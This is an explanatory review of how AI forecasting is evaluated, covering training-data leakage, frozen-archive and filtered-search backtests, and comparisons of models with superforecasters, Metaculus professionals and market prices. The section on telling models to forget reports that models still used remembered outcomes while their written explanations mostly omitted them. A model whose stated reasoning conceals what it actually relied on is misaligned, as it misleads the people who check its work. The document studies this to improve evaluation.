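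Zhang and Stadie showed that the standard check for leakage can give false positives. They tested five flagship models on questions from ForecastBench, keeping for each model only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its training cutoff, so it could not have memorised any outcome. They measured how far each model's Brier score improved on the crowd's, and compared the earlier half of its questions with the later half. Relative to the crowd, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The standard check would have flagged all four for leakage.

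The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, passed. Because its cutoff was late, its questions covered only March to July 2026, which left little time for its knowledge to become outdated. When Zhang and Stadie restricted every model to questions from those months, no gap was significant, and GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

Collecting more questions provably can't solve the problem of leakage. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1, judging by the scores alone. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either, because the model might have done worse on the earlier questions without it.

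### How much a partial leak is worth

A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie describe a leak as pulling the honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

Here w is 0 if nothing leaks and 1 if the model knows the answer. Suppose the model would forecast 0.4 without a leak, w is 0.5, and the event happens. The forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, and its squared error falls from 0.6² = 0.36 to 0.3² = 0.09. A full leak would reduce the error to 0, so a w of 0.5 gives 0.27/0.36, or 75%, of the largest possible reduction.

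In general, the leak multiplies the distance to the outcome by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². The gain is therefore

honest squared error × w(2 − w).

With w at only 0.3, the model gets 51% of the full gain. If a model would have given 95% to an event that happened without any leakage, its squared error would be 0.0025, so leakage could barely improve its score. The large gains come from surprising outcomes that the training data covered well. Those are the questions to check for leakage, and the average share of contaminated questions is a poor measure of how much leakage improves the score.

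Zhang and Stadie tested this by deliberately putting leaks in training data. They trained two copies of an open Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about the forecast questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's left them out. They randomly assigned each of the 988 questions 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents. The copy trained on outcomes gained nothing on questions with no documents, about 0.01 in Brier score on those with one, and 0.063 on those with 64. At 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest. The formula predicted the gains fairly well but overestimated them on the hardest questions, where the model learned less of the leaked information. It also assumes that leaks always move forecasts towards the truth, which a false or outdated report might not do.

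### Two ways to measure leakage

Scores alone cannot separate leakage from recency, so Zhang and Stadie use outside information. One method uses the exact date of the training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If the scores suddenly get worse at that date, by more than the gradual trend would explain, this indicates leakage.

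This method assumes that the published cutoff is right and that nothing else changes abruptly on that date. It also measures leakage only near the cutoff, where the training data may contain few reports of the latest outcomes. The jump can therefore be small even when leakage on older questions is heavy.

The jump can also overstate the gain from leaked answers. In the planted-leak experiment it was 0.052, about twice the true average gain of 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "No", which made the contaminated model more likely to predict "No" in general. That made its forecasts on later questions worse and widened the gap.

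The other method uses a comparison model that cannot have memorised the outcomes. In a hypothetical example, the tested model's Brier score is 0.06 worse after the cutoff than before it, and the comparison model's is 0.04 worse on the same questions. Recency accounts for 0.04 of the tested model's decline, so the remaining 0.02 is leakage. If the tested model scored 0.12 on the earlier questions, its corrected score on them is 0.14.

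The comparison model may be better or worse overall, but without leakage, its scores must change over time by the same amount as the tested model's. A comparison model too weak to benefit from recent knowledge breaks this assumption and makes leakage look larger. With GPT-5 as the comparison, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in any of five models. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the leakage estimate for their main test model rose to 0.055.

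There was one suspicious change, at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025. Its advantage over forecasts that its predecessors had made in real time suddenly fell by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, and a second comparison, with different models, found a change of 0.034 that was not statistically significant. This is fair evidence of some leakage around that date, but a weak basis for correcting GPT-5.5's scores in general.

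The findings of no leakage need similar care because the comparisons with GPT-5 could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10. Liptay and colleagues' two best models were 0.012 apart, so a leak large enough to reverse such a ranking could easily go unnoticed.

### Environments that imitate the past

Researchers can try to keep later information away from the model instead of measuring leakage afterwards. The designs differ in what information the model can access.

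| Design | What the model can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | The whole web | Slow and impossible to repeat |
| Frozen collection | Pages saved before the outcome | Useful pages may be missing |
| Filter that sees the answer | Today's web, minus pages flagged as leaks | Misses some leaks and removes some fair evidence |
| Claim-by-claim date checks | Claims whose dates pass the check | Cannot see knowledge that the model leaves unstated |

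#### Frozen document collections

Liptay and colleagues built Bench to the Future 2 from questions they had asked in October 2025, before anyone knew the answers. They had also saved an average of about 10,100 web pages per question. They later removed questions whose answers people could already have known when the questions were asked. These steps address hindsight in the questions and changes to web pages after publication.

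The search tool sends each query to a live search engine, drops every result without a saved copy and writes new summaries from the saved pages. The saved pages are old, but a current search engine still ranks them, so some of the "wuhan" problem remains.

A frozen collection may also lack the page a forecaster needs. On 89 of 200 especially difficult questions, none of Claude Opus 4.6's eight forecasts was on the right side of 50%. Liptay and colleagues could not tell whether the evidence was missing, the questions were too hard or the outcomes were unlikely.

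Another frozen design, *FutureSim* (2026), releases dated news articles one day at a time, so that a model can revise its forecasts as a real forecaster would. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) also uses a frozen design, with an archive built from dated news captures and old versions of Wikipedia pages.

None of this affects what the model learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7 has a training cutoff in January 2026 and appeared to answer the October 2025 questions using knowledge of later events, so Liptay and colleagues compared only models with earlier cutoffs.

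In the third edition of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5 may have seen some answers in training, because the questions date from late April and May 2026 and its training data run into May. FutureSearch tested for this by asking the model about five results from that period, such as the winner of the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. The model was also near-certain less often than most of its rivals. These checks make widespread memorisation unlikely, although five questions are very few. FutureSearch acknowledges that more recent background knowledge may still have helped, so Claude Opus 5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 (0.120 against 0.132, where lower is better) may partly reflect its later cutoff.

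#### Filters that see the answer

In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let the model search today's web but filtered what it found through a second language model. This second model was given the question, the forecast date and the correct answer, and it removed any search result or page that gave away the answer or contained a date after the forecast date. For a football match on 17 January 2026, it blocked the headline "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" and an interview from two days later.

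On 61 past questions, five models scored 25 to 37 points lower (out of 100) with the filter on. GPT-5.4 fell from 64 to 33. Without search, the models scored 9 to 15, so most of the lost points had come from the web rather than from memory.

A large fall does not prove that the filter removed only leaks. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can block a genuinely early article because the article points strongly to the right answer, which would make the task harder than it was at the time. The filter can also make the task easier by removing an old article that first pointed to the wrong answer and was later corrected, because the original version would have misled a forecaster on the day.

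Chai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between filtered scores and live scores. They calculated it from eleven points, most of them repeated runs of the same systems, and those systems used only two underlying models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that the filter would rank a wider range of models correctly.

Filters can have a low error rate per page and still let a leak into many forecasts. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its date filter and found leaks in 1.37%. If leaks occurred at random, a system that read 100 results would have a 75% chance of seeing at least one. Combining several simple defences therefore works better than relying on one. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* combines a date filter with a check for pages that have changed, and blocks prediction-market pages.

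#### Why telling the model to forget fails

The simplest way to try to keep a model from using answers it remembers is to tell it to use only what was known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, setting the date at 1 January 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on questions that had resolved before their training cutoffs.

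That figure is a before-and-after comparison, so recency or easier questions could explain part of it. The human crowd scored about the same on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, which makes easier questions a less likely explanation. Better evidence comes from two models with different cutoffs. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on later questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have used the outcomes or the news leading up to them, but the instruction should have excluded both. Each model's scores also worsened sharply at its own cutoff.

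Some explanations clearly showed that a model had used later information. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian ratifications, which came after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from. But most explanations didn't mention later events. Reasoning models referred to them in only 1.2% of explanations, compared with 1.8% for the other models, yet kept a larger advantage on the older questions (0.097 against 0.067). An explanation that doesn't mention later events is therefore poor evidence that the model forecast without using them.

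#### Claim-by-claim date checks

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's reasoning instead of relying on the instruction. Their system splits the reasoning into individual factual claims and searches for the earliest date each was public. It discards claims that are too recent, looks for older evidence to replace them, and makes the final forecast using only the approved claims.

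To measure leakage, the study repeated forecasts with different subsets of the claims and estimated how much each claim had influenced the probability. Claims from after the forecast date accounted for 5.2% of this influence when Qwen3.5 worked without search. Adding a search engine with a date filter raised the figure to 13.1%, and the claim checks cut it to 1.8%. The Brier score worsened only from 0.146 to 0.161, and some of the lost accuracy had presumably come from the leaks.

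On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, 2.7% to 4.2% of the influence still came from leaked claims, all of it through search. Li and colleagues' results also imply that the checks can miss a remembered outcome, because they cover only what the model writes down. The outcome might affect which true and properly dated facts the model mentions without appearing in any claim itself.

### Questions to ask of a published backtest

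- **Did every question resolve after the model's release?** If the researchers relied on the training cutoff instead, they should have left a gap of a few months. An instruction to ignore later events is not a substitute.
- **Who wrote the questions, and when?** Questions written before the outcome are best. For the rest, check that both "yes" and "no" could have been settled by the date of the test.
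- **What could the model search?** A search engine's date filter is not enough on its own. For any other filter, ask how many forecasts received a leak, as well as how many pages contained one.
- **How far were the questions from each model's cutoff?** If one model's training data ended in June 2025 and another's in May 2026, part of the difference in their scores may be recency.
- **How large a leak could the checks have missed?** "No significant leakage" means little if the test could detect only an effect several times larger than the claimed improvement.
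- **Has the same system taken a live test?** The prompts, search tools and model version should match those in the backtest. If the live score is much worse on comparable questions, it is the one to trust.

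## Language models against skilled human forecasters

In 2023, GPT-4 forecast about as well as a coin toss in a public tournament. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems roughly matched groups of skilled human forecasters on the two main live tests that include them. But most of the questions scored so far resolved within months, and one of the tests still uses human forecasts from 2024.

### The first comparisons

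In 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October and attracted 843 participants. The questions covered subjects such as US politics, large technology companies and the war in Ukraine. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median human forecast, and its score did not differ significantly from the score from answering 50% every time. The test used questions whose outcomes were not yet known, but it covered only one model and a small set of questions.

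In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions to twelve models and compared their median forecast on each with the median of 925 people in another three-month tournament. The models' Brier score was 0.20 and the people's was 0.19, a difference well within chance. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, the twelve models together did significantly better than always forecasting 50%. But 31 questions can reveal only large differences, and the human score was only modestly better than the 0.25 that results from always forecasting 50%. The models also leaned towards "yes", with an average forecast significantly above 50% although the outcomes split almost evenly.

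Two later claims that AI had matched or beaten people rested on backtests. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence up to May, casts doubt on both. The system 539 scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd, but its developers had recalibrated its forecasts and not the crowd's. Without recalibration, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. A little leakage could account for leads as small as 0.002 and 0.003.

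### How ForecastBench compares models with people

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench as a live test. Bastani and colleagues explain that each fortnightly round has 500 yes-or-no questions, half of them "dataset questions" and half "market questions".

Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. One question from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. The prompt includes the current value, so a good forecast depends more on how often such figures change than on the news.

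The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Examples from the same round include whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The overall score gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

Developers can compete on two leaderboards. The Baseline leaderboard is for models without search or other tools, and their prompts leave out the market price. The Tournament leaderboard allows any tools, further training or combination of models, and its prompts include a recent market price. Claims of parity with superforecasters refer to the Tournament leaderboard, where some of a system's score may come from the market price.

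The institute collected the human forecasts in the summer of 2024 from superforecasters and from members of the public with little or no forecasting experience. The benchmark scores each group's median forecast on each question. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reports the first results. Leading models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo were only about as accurate as the public's median, even with news articles and market forecasts, and were significantly less accurate than the superforecasters' median.

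### From a clear gap to likely parity

By October 2025 the models had overtaken the public, whose median forecast ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when only the superforecasters ranked higher. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

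*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 in January 2026. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the superforecaster benchmark by 2028, the median AI expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters overall. The best was from Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this the more significant result because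 market questions more often concern one-off events that call for judgment.

The evidence for parity is stronger for some of these systems than for others. For each system, the institute calculated the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least the observed margin if the two were equally accurate. This probability, the one-sided p-value, was 0.41 for Cassi, so a gap like Cassi's would be common between equally accurate forecasters. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only when the p-value is below 0.05, so all four systems count as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But a p-value of 0.14 would not be surprising if the superforecasters still had a modest lead.

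In its announcement, the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better, because the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It adds that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve.

Superforecasters and the best specialised systems still had close scores in the autumn. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives a Brier Index of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the systems, a difference of about 0.0006 in Brier score. The public scored 62.8. Language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61, still below the public. These figures probably come from the Baseline leaderboard, where models have neither search nor market prices, which would explain why the models look worse here than in the October 2025 rankings.

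Harford also points out that an index of 69 is closer to 50, the score for always answering 50%, than to a perfect 100. This is a fair warning against treating either the models or the human forecasters as infallible. But the events involve chance, so no forecaster can reach 100, and we don't know how close 69 is to the best possible score.

### The dispute over the 2024 human scores

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the July announcement. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in July 2024. The 2024 superforecasters and the latest systems have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The institute agrees that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

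An error in adjusting the old baseline could favour either AI or people. The people were more clearly disadvantaged by having only the tools of 2024. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Superforecasters with the AI tools of 2026 might well beat their own old scores, but that would no longer be a comparison between people and machines.

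Good Judgment also objects that the people in the benchmark forecast largely alone and seldom updated, whereas its own professional teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The company cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. The median of many separate forecasts provides some of the benefit of a team, but people forecasting alone can't share a fact that only one of them has noticed. The benchmark may therefore understate what a superforecasting team can do.

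The company also questions whether the benchmark resembles what its clients ask about. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on statistics, though they came from the half of the benchmark meant to test judgment. This is a good reason not to assume parity on questions about, for example, a foreign government's intentions, though it doesn't undermine parity on ForecastBench's own questions.

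Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters in the February survey also warned that, with so many systems entering, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, according to Dominus. Suppose that 20 systems are slightly worse than superforecasters and each has a 10% chance of ranking above them by luck. If those chances were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one system did so. But the systems answer many of the same questions and tend to make similar errors, so the true figure would be lower. Luck is a weaker explanation when several systems from different companies reach about the same level, as they did in July.

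Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since cheap AI forecasts of equal quality would threaten its business. It says language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small. Anyone can check its objections about the age of the human forecasts and the choice of questions, which don't depend on its client work.

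A new set of human forecasts would settle part of the dispute. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford wrote that the institute was gathering more human forecasts. No results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another round in the old format would just go out of date again. It wants a continuing competition in which forecasters can update their predictions and decision-makers choose the questions.

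### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus already runs a test that avoids several of these problems. Its FutureEval tournaments put the same questions to bots and to ten human forecasters, called "Pros", at nearly the same time. Metaculus selects the Pros for their forecasting records and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that from January to April 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. One question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could answer only in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. A Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the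 forecast was therefore relying on slightly older news than the bots.

The bot team consists of the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get in through luck on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score in each season with a Pro comparison. A negative score means the Pros did better.

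| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 0.935 |

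The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval is estimated from the p-value, and the spring p-value is double the one-sided 0.247 that Metaculus gives.

The scores are averages of 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros', so they can be converted into probabilities. A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, the bots typically gave it about 65%. A score of −1.25 corresponds to 79.0%, and −0.26 to 79.8%.

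The bots narrowed the gap unevenly. Their scores were lower in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, although the intervals are wide enough that the true gap may hardly have changed over those four seasons. The big improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and Metaculus published no Pro comparison in between. Differences on individual questions also shrank. Judging by the intervals, the standard deviation of the head-to-head scores fell from about 42 points to 18. Bots and Pros were therefore giving much more similar forecasts, and the small average difference in spring was not only the result of large wins and losses cancelling out.

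In spring, the bot team did worse than the Pros on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but better on numerical ones (+3.47). The multiple-choice result is based on only nine questions and the numerical result on 27, so Metaculus advises against giving these differences much weight.

These results weaken one of Good Judgment's arguments. The Pros could discuss their forecasts and answered the same questions as the bots in 2026, yet the bots came close to matching them. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' reports that Pros had won every comparison "by a large margin". That was true of the seasons up to mid-2025, but the spring and summer results have since made it out of date. Good Judgment's point that the tournament's questions are all short-term is still valid.

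### Why "not significantly different" does not mean equal

A p-value of 0.935 means that if bots and Pros were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 93.5% of the time. A value this high can mean that the two sides are equal, or that the test was too small or too noisy to tell them apart, so it is not strong evidence that they are equally good.

In the fourth quarter of 2024, the bots scored −8.9 against the professionals, a difference that was not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Concluding from this that bots had caught up would have been misleading, because the professionals won the next two seasons by 17.7 and 20.03 points.

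The confidence interval is more informative because it shows which gaps remain plausible. In summer 2026 it ran from about 6.5 points in the Pros' favour to 6.0 points in the bots' favour. The spring interval was narrower, so the spring result is stronger evidence that the two teams are close, even though its measured gap was larger and its p-value smaller.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole interval lies within that limit. The spring result would just pass with a limit of 5 points but fail with a limit of 2, while the summer result would fail with either. Metaculus did not set a limit beforehand, and it warns against calling the spring result a tie.

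More questions would narrow the interval only slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of their number. Given the spread of scores in spring, an interval of plus or minus 1 point would require about 1,300 shared questions. At 99 questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting them would take more than four years, and the bots would have changed completely by then. The results from the two seasons of 2026 do rule out, with some confidence, a human lead as large as the one in early 2025.

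### One system, one person or a crowd

A crowd's forecast is usually better than that of its typical member, so it matters whether a study compares an AI system with a person or with a group. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 70% and 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.117. The average of their forecasts is 70%, with a squared error of 0.09. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. For any group,

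average squared error of the members = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts.

The average forecast therefore always scores at least as well as the members do on average, and the improvement is larger when they disagree more. The median isn't guaranteed to do this on every question, but it usually helps in much the same way.

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the superforecasters' median. A reader commenting on the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues called this unfair to the models, and suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. A system that matches the median of a superforecaster panel is probably more accurate than most of the panel's members are individually. However, many leading systems also combine several forecasts. The xAI system that tied for second place in January averaged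 eight forecasts from one model, and Cassi's system combined forecasts from several models. Combining runs of similar models tends to help less than combining people who think differently, because the runs share more of their errors.

Metaculus also ranks people and bots individually, and the Pros have stayed ahead in those rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and the two best bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, beat only the lowest-ranked Pro. In summer, when the teams' average scores were almost the same, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

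These results are compatible with near-equal team scores. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25, so part of the bots' success came from combining them. Metaculus also points out that luck affects individual rankings more than team scores. GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5 peer points per question in spring and the top Pro averaged 25.3, but their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

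Ranking by total score also put some bots at a disadvantage. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the ten Pros had, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average may have been partly luck, with a confidence interval from 11 to 35. Still, the bots would have compared better with the Pros in a ranking by average score than in the ranking by total score, where nine of the ten Pros beat every bot.

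The team results are the relevant ones for a company deciding whether to replace a panel of professional forecasters. Most organisations have no such panel, and their realistic alternative may be one capable employee with other work to do. None of these tests compares a bot with that person, although the models' lead over the public's median forecast on ForecastBench in October 2025 suggests that a good system would often do better.

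### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament in which bots compete with anyone who wants to enter. A bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). In the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the contest was still running. The bot laertes led with 661 points, followed by two human forecasters with 621 and 588, and then by the bots cassi and manticAI.

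De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He attributes this mainly to the amount of research they can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

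He also compares the Cup results to exhibition matches, and there are good reasons to treat them with caution. The best human forecasters may not enter, and those who do may not have time to keep up with every question. When several bots compete, the top bot's score probably reflects luck as well as skill.

Cup rankings also depend on which entrants one counts. In the spring Cup, Metaculus entered a bot that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple fixed prompt and a news search. It finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. But it also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. Its high overall percentile came largely from the many people who had answered few questions.

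### Ordinary models are further behind

Specialised forecasting systems produced all the best results of 2026. In its May review, Metaculus put the best model on its fixed-prompt leaderboard about 16 peer points behind the Pros, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A straight-line projection suggested that these simple bots would overtake the Pros around June 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, is more optimistic, putting general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems and expecting them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Both estimates are imprecise, but they imply that someone who types a question into a chatbot should not yet expect the accuracy of a tournament winner.

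### Conditional questions and forecasts about AI

Most questions in these tests are about whether something will happen, but people making decisions more often want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. Alexander's example of such a conditional question is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock-market crash.

About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. They would not guess how the systems compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a new test, but for now these comparisons are informed opinion.

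Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A single miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, and a test that compares people with machines will not reveal errors that both share.

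## Language models against market prices

A market price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by trading, and the trade pushes the price towards the right value. The price is also free to look up. Where people trade heavily on a question, a language model is worth paying for only if it forecasts more accurately than the price.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Researchers have long known that bettors tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes and underpay for likely ones, a pattern that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) calls the favourite-longshot bias.

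Market prices are weaker forecasts where little money is traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared Kalshi's election prices with statistical models based on polls. None of the models would have made money against Kalshi in the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million. One model clearly beat Kalshi in the House districts, where the contracts were six days old and accounted for less than a thousandth of Kalshi's election trading.

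The market price should also date from the same time as the model's information. A market's last price reflects news up to the final hours, so *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which tested models without access to news after their training cutoffs, compared each model with the last price before its cutoff. According to Dominus, prices on 3,175 ForecastBench questions were more accurate on the day the forecasts were due (Brier score 0.0767) than ten days earlier (0.0843).

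### What copying the price would score

ForecastBench's Tournament prompts include a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. A system could simply repeat that price, so its own contribution is only its improvement on it. Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, used 423,396 resolved forecasts to calculate the score for repeating the price. The table shows the results on the Brier Index as of August 2026.

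| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the benchmark's own models had a median score of 51.5, little better than always answering 50%. Giving them the price raised the median to 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.93, so their adjustments apparently made the forecasts worse on average. The comparison is approximate because the medians are taken over many rounds, while 70.93 is for the whole pool of questions.

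Dominus' main result is that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and none scored significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. The correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false positives among the results counted as significant to 5%.

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment uses the due-date price, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so the headline is slightly wrong about which price the 442 entries did worse than. A system that copied the price in its prompt would do worse than the newer price by about 0.008 in Brier score, and over enough questions that difference would be statistically significant. The count of 442 therefore probably overstates how many entries did worse than the price they were given. Comparing entries with the 70.93 line avoids this problem. Of the 273 entries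 on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no higher than that line, though this count does not account for chance.

The newer price is still a fair standard for a system that can look it up online. The Forecasting Research Institute gave Dominus a similar reason for using the newer price.

The rest of the analysis fits the institute's method as Bastani and colleagues describe it. Dominus' formula also gives the superforecasters an index of 75.58, which rounds to the leaderboard's 75.6. This supports the scoring arithmetic but doesn't check the significance tests, for which readers have to rely on the code Dominus links.

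### Cassi and the superforecasters

Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to convincingly beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.0220 better than that of the due-date price (95% confidence interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004). The superforecasters' score was 0.0173 better (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should have their own test, without the correction, because others had singled them out weeks earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in its July announcement, and Good Judgment named the superforecasters in its reply.

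This argument is stronger for the superforecasters. The benchmark's designers chose them as the human reference in 2024, before anyone had a score. The institute named Cassi because it already ranked highly on market questions, so the choice depended partly on the results that Dominus then tested. Ninety of the 527 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of the 90 had any real advantage, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.004 would still be about 30%. About two apparent winners would also be expected by luck at the usual threshold, and Dominus found two.

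The weakness of the superforecasters' result is its small sample of 57 resolved questions. Both results are reasonable evidence of some forecasting skill beyond what the market price already reflects, but neither is conclusive. Cassi's result will be easier to check because its system can keep answering new questions.

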